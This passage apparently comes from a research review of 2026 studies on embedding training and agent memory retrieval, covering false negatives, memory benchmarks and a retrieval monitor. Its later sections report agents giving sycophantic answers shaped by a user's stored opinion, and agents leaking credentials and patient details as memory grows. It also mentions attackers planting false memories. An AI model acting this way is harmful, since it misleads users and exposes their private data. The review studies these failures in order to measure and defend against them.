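Tian, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *HiNS*, switched off in-batch negatives to avoid false negative pairs. They generated conversations of 40 messages between two invented people and had a language model write six queries about each conversation, with 5 to 12 messages as correct answers. This gave 201,462 training examples. Each example had 15 negatives, of which 30% were hard (messages on the same topic by the other speaker), 30% medium (messages from elsewhere in the conversation) and 40% easy (messages from other conversations).

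They fine-tuned BGE-small, the embedding model that Reflex-Guard also uses, and tested it in Mem0, a memory system that retrieves notes by cosine similarity. The table gives the average F1 score on the LoCoMo benchmark. F1 measures how many words the agent's answer shares with a reference answer.

| Negatives in training | F1 |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.2254 |
| Hard only | 0.2233 |
| Hard and medium | 0.2197 |
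| Hard and easy | 0.2384 |
| Hard, medium and easy | 0.2449 |

The full mix improved the score by about two points out of 100, and by seven points with the larger BGE-base model. But Tian and colleagues report no training run with in-batch negatives on, so none of the gain can be attributed to switching them off.

In-batch negatives might even have helped. The easy negatives, which were messages from other conversations, made the largest difference, and nearly all in-batch negatives would also come from other conversations. If each right answer forms its own training example and batches of 512 are random, an anchor has only a 1% to 3% chance of sharing its batch with another right answer to its query, which would be wrongly treated as a negative. A message from another conversation could still fit a query by accident, since many people would give similar answers about how they spend their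 weekends.

The chosen negatives probably also include some false negatives, although the paper describes them all as true negatives. Its formula allows the medium group to contain any message from the conversation that the language model did not list as an answer, including messages by the right person on the right topic. A third of the queries concern topics that both speakers share. For these queries, the method can use the other speaker's messages as hard negatives, even though those messages may be partly right answers.

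Training for memory lookup also slightly reduced accuracy at sorting film reviews by sentiment, from 87.9% to 86.3%, but raised the score for clustering newsgroup posts from 34.9 to 36.9.

### Removing near-copies from a library of skills

*SkillRouter* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the removal of false negatives more directly. It studies *skill retrieval*, in which an agent looks up written instructions for a task instead of notes about a user. Its library holds about 80,000 skills, many of which do the same job under different names, so a skill for transcribing audio could easily become a negative for a request that it would satisfy.

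Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 embedding model on 37,979 pairs of requests and skills, with ten mined negatives per request. They dropped a negative if it had the same name as the correct skill, shared most of its text, or had a similarity to it above 0.92, which removed about 10% of the negatives. They still used in-batch negatives.

| Training | Right skill ranked first | Share of right skills in the top ten |
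|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered negatives | 61.3% | 67.2% |
| Filtered negatives | 65.3% | 68.8% |

The filter makes the remaining negatives slightly easier, but it targets near-copies, so most of what it removes should be false negatives. The evidence is weak because the test has only 75 requests, and a difference of four percentage points is three requests. Even if the filter fixed three and broke none, an exact test would give a *p*-value of 0.25. According to *SkillRep* (2026), the trained model also does worse than its untrained starting point on SRA-Bench, another skill benchmark, so the training as a whole did not help on those requests, whatever the filter contributed.

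### Other memory retrievers

*vstash* (Steffens, 2026) compared two sets of negatives for a document memory that runs on the user's own computer. Training BGE-small with in-batch negatives raised its score on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, from 64.6 to 68.3. Adding hard negatives that either keyword search or embedding search ranked highly, but not both, raised the score to 69.5. The experiment did not remove false negatives, and it tested document search rather than retrieval of personal memories.

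Steffens also tried a loss that uses one chosen negative at a time and no in-batch negatives, and the score collapsed to 5.5. Steffens attributes the drop to the loss, but that run also had nearly seven times the learning rate and an extra pass through the data, so it is poor evidence that memory retrievers need in-batch negatives.

In *MemReranker*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a reranker that reorders embedding search results for agent memory. To filter the training data, they used a second model to check any negative that scored above the positive, and removed labelling errors. They kept negatives that scored up to 0.2 below the positive, along with a fifth of the easier ones. On LoCoMo, the smaller model's average precision rose from 0.643 to 0.715, but the training also added new dialogue data and graded labels from larger language models, and they report no run without the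 filter.

Such a filter would probably miss the false negatives that matter for associations. If the salsa lessons appeared as a negative for the remark about the office party, their low similarity to the remark would make them look like a safe negative. The second model might not help either. When Shi used the larger MemReranker model to reorder Madeleine's results, correct answers on LoCoMo-Plus fell from 52.4% to 31.9%, because the reranker gave higher ranks to memories that resembled each remark.

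## Benchmark tests of agent memory and retrieval monitors

Most tests of agent memory involve no retraining. Researchers give a finished system a long history, ask it questions and count the wrong answers. The more useful benchmarks also record whether the system stored the needed note, whether the lookup returned it and whether the language model could use it. Without these checks, a wrong answer is weak evidence about the embedding model, because any other part of the system could have caused it.

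### Memories related by consequence

If a user has mentioned a tree-nut allergy, an assistant should bring it up when the user later asks for a macaron recipe. The allergy and the request have no words or subject in common, and are connected only by the fact that macarons contain almond flour. In *Keep It InMind*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 125 such cases in a benchmark called InMind. They placed each fact in the middle of a long record of conversations, ran 38 more sessions and then tested the system twice, once by asking for the fact directly and once with a request whose right answer depended on it.

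| Set-up | Direct question answered | Fact reached the model | Dependent request answered well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact placed in view | not tested | 100% | 84.0% |
| Plain lookup, MiniLM | 92.0% | 0.8% | 9.6% |
| Plain lookup, text-embedding-3-large | 97.6% | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| A-Mem, text-embedding-3-large | 100% | 12.0% | 9.6% |
| MemoryOS, text-embedding-3-large | 96.8% | 7.2% | 14.4% |
| Profile always in view | 98.4% | not reported | 68.8% |

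The systems could repeat the stored facts on request, and the language model usually knew the connection, so the failure was in the lookup. No retrieval set-up scored above 16.0% on the dependent requests, and even that figure overstates how well lookup worked. With MiniLM, plain lookup returned the fact in only one of 125 cases, yet the model answered 12 correctly, presumably because a careful answer sometimes includes a warning, such as one about almonds, that the model would give any user.

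Li and colleagues chose cases for InMind that are hard for similarity search. They discarded 700 of 1,000 candidates because keyword search or MiniLM easily matched the fact to the request. InMind therefore shows what happens when a needed fact doesn't resemble the request, but not how often that happens.

On the embedding side, the most likely cause is a lack of relevant training pairs. People rarely write an allergy statement next to a request for macarons. Shi's invented life stories supplied such pairs and raised recall on InMind. False negative pairs are a poor explanation. Even if the allergy note and the macaron request appeared in the same batch, their similarity would already be low, so the loss would hardly push them apart. Limited embedding size doesn't explain much either. Text-embedding-3-large has eight times as many dimensions as MiniLM, and it raised retrieval for all six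 memory systems, but never above 12.0%.

The memory software matters at least as much. For the last row of the table, Li and colleagues replaced the lookup with a text file of up to 200 lines. A language model rewrote the file after every session, and the assistant always had it in context. Such a file eventually fills up. Keeping a profile is also not enough by itself, because MemoryOS keeps one and the needed fact seldom reached it.

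Repeated searching didn't help. A-RAG, an agent that can search up to 15 times before it answers, scored 4.8% with MiniLM and 7.2% with the larger model. If a user asks whether lilies would make a good centrepiece, a search about flowers won't find the note about the user's cat. To find it, the agent would have to connect lilies with cat poisoning and then search for a cat.

### Similar memories confused with one another

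The opposite failure happens when too many notes resemble the request. For example, a user asks what Sarah decided after her appointment in late March, and the lookup returns a decision she made after a different appointment. Yang, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *RaMem*, call this *context collapse*. When they tested SimpleMem, a system that stores compressed notes, on LoCoMo, a related note from the wrong time or session ranked first for 44% to 54% of questions, depending on the language model.

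It is unclear whether these percentages cover all the questions or only the subset that the paper defines as easily confused. They probably cover all of them, because the paper's own system ranked a wrong note first 35% of the time with GPT-4.1-mini in the same comparison, close to the 34% reported for the full set in another table.

That system, RaMem, stores the time, session and participants with each note and prefers notes that fit the time in the question. It lowered the range from 44–54% to 35–48%. Removing the session data while keeping the same embedding model raised the share of questions with a wrong note in first place from 27% to 52%, among questions that refer to a time. This is the best evidence that memory software that ignores dates is a large part of the problem.

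The remaining errors could occur because the training data lacked the relevant contrasts. Ordinary search data seldom requires a model to use dates to distinguish two accounts of the same person's appointments. False negative pairs explain the errors less well, because the unsuitable notes are too close to the question. These pairs could contribute indirectly if they lowered the right note's score enough for a wrong one to rank above it.

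Deng (2026), in *Entity-Collision*, tested whether the choice of embedding model affects such confusions. Deng wrote groups of up to 16 notes about the same entity with different answers, so that keyword search could only guess among them, and then added an embedding model's similarity scores. BGE-large ranked the right note first 8 to 14 percentage points more often than MiniLM on questions about projects, but 2.7 to 11.7 points less often on questions about tools and technical facts. Deng concludes that a larger model isn't always better. BGE-large has about 15 times as many parameters as MiniLM, not 2.7 times as the paper reports, which is the ratio of their embedding lengths.

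In the paper's description of the test, every note follows the pattern "X uses Y for Z", and the question asks what X uses for Z. No embedding model could beat chance on such questions, because they contain no clue to the right answer. But BGE-large improved on keyword search by up to 20 points, so the real questions presumably contain a clue that the description leaves out.

The benefit also depended on the data. On LoCoMo, adding MiniLM's scores to keyword search lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 points on two of the five question types and made no clear difference on the other three. BGE-large raised overall accuracy by about three points. The embedding model evidently affects which similar notes an agent confuses. But BGE-large and MiniLM differ in training data as well as size, so Deng's comparison can't separate the effects of false negative pairs from those of absent contrasts.

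### Lost conditions and details

A memory system can lose an important detail when it stores a memory, before any retrieval takes place. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a character, Thorne, who builds clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. One memory system stored that Thorne builds automatons and keeps a motivation chart, but dropped the threshold. Asked whether Thorne would start one at a motivation of 5, the agent answered "probably not" and added that he might tinker. The correct answer was a definite no. The same kind of loss could be dangerous, as in the paper's example of a system shortening "deathly allergic to peanuts" to "allergic to peanuts".

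This failure comes from the memory software. The lookup returned the right notes, but the system had never stored the number, so no change to the embedding model could recover it.

Garg and colleagues used a language model to classify each error as a storage, summarising, retrieval or reasoning error. The model's labels matched human labels 98.4% of the time on a checked sample. In the hardest version of the test, which spreads the condition over three sentences, all four memory systems lost conditions when they summarised.

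Storing every conversation word for word rules out these errors, but it made retrieval worse. Verbatim storage did worst on questions that need several notes. One such question depends on three notes: Carlos adores rainy afternoons, rainy afternoons prompt him to bake banana bread, and banana bread makes him post cheerful photos. The question is what he ends up doing on the afternoons he adores. It resembles only the first note, and one of the memory systems returned that note without the other two.

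Retrieval may have missed the photo note because the embedding model was not trained on such pairs, and nothing in ordinary data links a question about afternoons to a note about photos. Memory software could also solve the problem by searching again with each note it finds. StructMem, which stores notes as a graph, did well on these chains but very badly on questions such as which hats to pack, where the user had mentioned a fedora, a beanie and a bucket hat on separate occasions. False negative pairs in training could push the embeddings of notes about hats apart, but Garg and colleagues did not vary the embedding model's training, so their results don't show whether this happened.

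### Whether general scores predict memory retrieval

Developers often choose an embedding model by its score on a general benchmark such as MTEB. *LMEB* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such scores predict how well a model retrieves memories. The study tested 30 embedding models on 193 memory retrieval tasks and correlated the results with the models' scores on MTEB's English search tasks. A correlation of 1 would mean that the general score predicts the memory score perfectly, and 0 would mean that it has no predictive value.

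| Type of memory | Correlation with MTEB search | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Events at particular times and places | 0.064 | 0.74 |
| Past conversations | 0.092 | 0.63 |
| General knowledge in documents | 0.187 | 0.32 |
| Tools, skills and past task experience | 0.537 | 0.002 |
| All 22 datasets | 0.267 | 0.15 |

General scores predicted performance with any confidence only for the retrieval of tools and skills. With only thirty models, however, the 95% confidence interval for the overall correlation runs from about −0.10 to 0.57, so a moderate relationship is still possible. Model size also predicted little. For example, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 embedding model scored 51.0 on past conversations, while the four-billion-parameter version scored 43.6.

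Three of the models in the full results allow a more direct comparison of training. They all start from the language model Mistral 7B and return embeddings of the same length, but their developers trained them differently.

| Model | Events | Conversations | Documents | Tools and skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | 60.6 | 55.0 | 53.2 | 56.3 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 61.5 | 56.4 | 58.7 | 58.0 |
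| NV-Embed-v2 | 68.5 | 56.4 | 62.2 | 58.8 |

The scores differ by nearly eight points on events and nine on documents, but by only 1.4 points on conversations. The training recipes therefore seem to matter a lot for events and documents but little for conversations, the kind of memory that chat assistants store most. The recipes use different data and hard negatives, and NV-Embed also uses a different method to combine the language model's internal states, so the score differences can't be attributed to false negative pairs.

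A reranker can correct many of the errors. Zhao and colleagues used Qwen3-Reranker-8B to reorder the first 100 results of a small embedding model, which raised the conversation score from 50.8 to 66.4. Many of the right notes were evidently among the 100 but ranked too low for an agent that reads only a few. But reranking made Shi's system worse at recalling associated statements.

### Swapping only the embedding model

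In *MemDelta*, Wang (2026) replaced only the embedding model in a memory pipeline. The pipeline split each conversation into 512-token chunks (tokens are words or parts of words), retrieved the ten closest chunks and gave them to GPT-4o-mini. Wang tested it on 500 questions from LongMemEval, another benchmark of long conversations.

| Question type | Questions | MiniLM | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
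| Something the user said in one session | 70 | 75.7% | 87.1% |
| Something the assistant said | 56 | 89.3% | 83.9% |
| The user's preferences | 30 | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Times and dates | 133 | 30.1% | 40.6% |
| Facts that changed | 78 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| Facts from several sessions | 133 | 24.1% | 35.3% |
| All | 500 | 47.2% | 53.4% |

Replacing MiniLM with another model raised accuracy by 6.2 points (*p* = 0.004). In one case, the user's commute takes 45 minutes each way, but MiniLM retrieved a passage that mentions "an hour each way" in a different context. The other model retrieved the right passage. Accuracy on preference questions fell by ten points, but this is a difference of only three questions out of 30, so it may be chance.

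A difference this large can reverse a comparison between memory systems. On 88 of the questions, the memory system Mem0 answered 72.7% correctly, while the plain pipeline answered 61.4% correctly with MiniLM and 73.9% with the other embedding model. Someone who tested the pipeline only with MiniLM would have credited Mem0's design with an 11-point gain.

Wang attributes the 6.2-point gain to embedding quality alone, but part of it may come from a faulty software setting. By default, the usual MiniLM embedding model processes only the first 256 tokens of a text, so it may have dropped half of every chunk. The two models also return embeddings of different lengths (384 and 1,536 numbers) and come from different developers. The experiment shows that the embedding model affects an agent's memory, but false negative pairs, absent pairs and truncated chunks could all have produced the difference.

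### The similarity cut-off

An agent can also go wrong by using a memory it should have ignored. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests two such errors. In *cross-domain leakage*, an irrelevant memory makes the answer worse. For instance, a user who asks for a punk musician for a comic book gets a character with the user's own corporate career and typewriter collection. In *sycophancy*, a stored opinion biases the answer. One user, a well-known interior designer, believes that looks should never be sacrificed for practicality. When asked about a junior designer's plan to use stain-resistant fabric in a family room, the models gave answers that favored the user's view and played down the plan.

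One remedy is to hide every memory whose cosine similarity to the request falls below a cut-off. Pulipaka and colleagues raised the cut-off from 0 to 60% and measured the average failure rates. They also tried having a language model choose which memories to show.

| Failure | Cut-off at 0 | Cut-off at 60% | Language model chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant memory spoils the answer | 50% | 0% | 31% |
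| Stored opinion biases the answer | 88% | 14% | nearly unchanged from no filter |
| Agent fails to use a helpful memory | 20% | 97% | 27% |

At 60%, the agent hardly used its memory at all. Most of the apparent gain in safety therefore probably came from switching memory off. For a cut-off *t*, the two kinds of retrieval error are

$$\text{helpful notes hidden}=P(s_{\text{helpful}}<t),\qquad \text{unwanted notes shown}=P(s_{\text{unwanted}}\ge t)$$

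where *s* is a note's similarity to the request and *P* is a probability. Raising *t* can only increase the first and decrease the second. A developer can avoid both errors only if nearly all helpful notes score higher than nearly all unwanted ones.

The benchmark is designed to make that separation difficult. Its helpful cases were supposed to use requests that don't mention the memory, such as "I need new wiper blades" from a user whose car is in the notes. The unwanted cases came from a search for combinations that made models fail. The rates are also calculated differently: a model fails a leakage or sycophancy case if any of three answers is bad, but it answers each helpful case only once. The rates aren't estimates of how often these failures happen in normal use.

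False negative pairs or missing training pairs could lower the scores of helpful notes, which would worsen the trade-off between retrieving helpful notes and excluding irrelevant ones. The memory software sets the cut-off, and a fixed value suits some embedding models much better than others. ST5-Base gives even random pairs a high similarity, so a cut-off of 60% would let most irrelevant notes through.

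Better embeddings would not solve the sycophancy cases, because the error is in how the language model uses the retrieved note. The designer's opinion about practicality is closely related to a question about practical fabric, so a good lookup should return it. Pulipaka and colleagues found that changing the model's instructions could reduce such failures while keeping more of the benefit of memory.

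### Unsafe answers as memory grows

*Remembering More, Risking More* measured whether harmless notes make an agent less safe as they accumulate. Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested eight memory designs on an invented medical practice and university office, and on real emails from the energy company Enron. After every 200 interactions, they froze the memory and gave the agent the same 40 requests. They attributed an unsafe answer to memory only if the agent answered safely without memory and the unsafe content came from a retrieved note.

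The rate of such answers generally rose as the memory grew. On the two invented histories, it reached roughly 30% to 50% for designs that search the whole history but mostly stayed between 10% and 20% for a design that favours recent notes. Shuffling the interactions didn't remove the trend, so the amount of stored content seems to matter more than its order. The researchers chose requests that had already caused trouble for at least one design in a pilot run, so these rates don't apply to ordinary requests. A random set of requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

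In one example, an assistant had read that one employee would receive £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000, and it summarised these figures as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000. The summary caused this error, which contrastive training could not have prevented.

Training that didn't contrast similar patients could contribute to leaks like the one between the two diabetic patients, as could software that doesn't restrict the search to one patient. False negative pairs are again an unlikely cause.

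Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested OpenClaw and a similar platform, SecLaw. They added up to 20,000 tokens of routine notes and checked whether the agent revealed passwords or other credentials in 20 everyday programming tasks. The upward trend appeared in all seven combinations of model and platform. With GPT-5.4, failures reached 10% on OpenClaw and 30% on SecLaw. Embedding training can't explain any of these failures, because neither platform looks up notes by similarity.

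### A test of a retrieval monitor

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested their retrieval monitor, which compares the people and attributes in the request with those in the retrieved notes. It caught 97.0% of the unsafe cases in the medical practice and 98.4% in the university office, both on held-out requests.

It also raised many false alarms. Its F1 scores of 0.692 and 0.573 imply that only about 54% and 40% of its warnings were right. These percentages are approximate because the published scores are averages over the eight memory designs. If the system answered without memory after every warning, it would lose useful notes in a large share of those cases.

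The study counts a case as unsafe only if a retrieved note caused the harm, so the high catch rates don't cover harm caused by failing to retrieve a note, such as one about an allergy. When the embedding model misses such a note, the monitor misses it too.

The embedding probably has less effect on how a monitor judges the cases it does examine. Monitors that read the text separated safe from unsafe cases better than those that used only similarity scores, note ages and similar details. A distorted similarity score would therefore cause most errors before the monitor examines a case, by changing which notes the lookup returns.

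Attackers can also plant false notes in an agent's memory. A monitor that checks a note against its nearest neighbours would depend more heavily on the embedding. Al-Tawaha and colleagues studied only harmless histories, so their results don't show how well a monitor detects corrupted memories.

Their test doesn't link the monitor's misses to how an embedding model was trained, and neither do the memory benchmarks above. Researchers could adapt the comparison suggested for detectors by running one monitor on retrievers trained with and without a mask, and counting harm from both missing and wrong notes. A third retriever, trained with added pairs such as the allergy and the macarons, would show whether absent pairs matter more.
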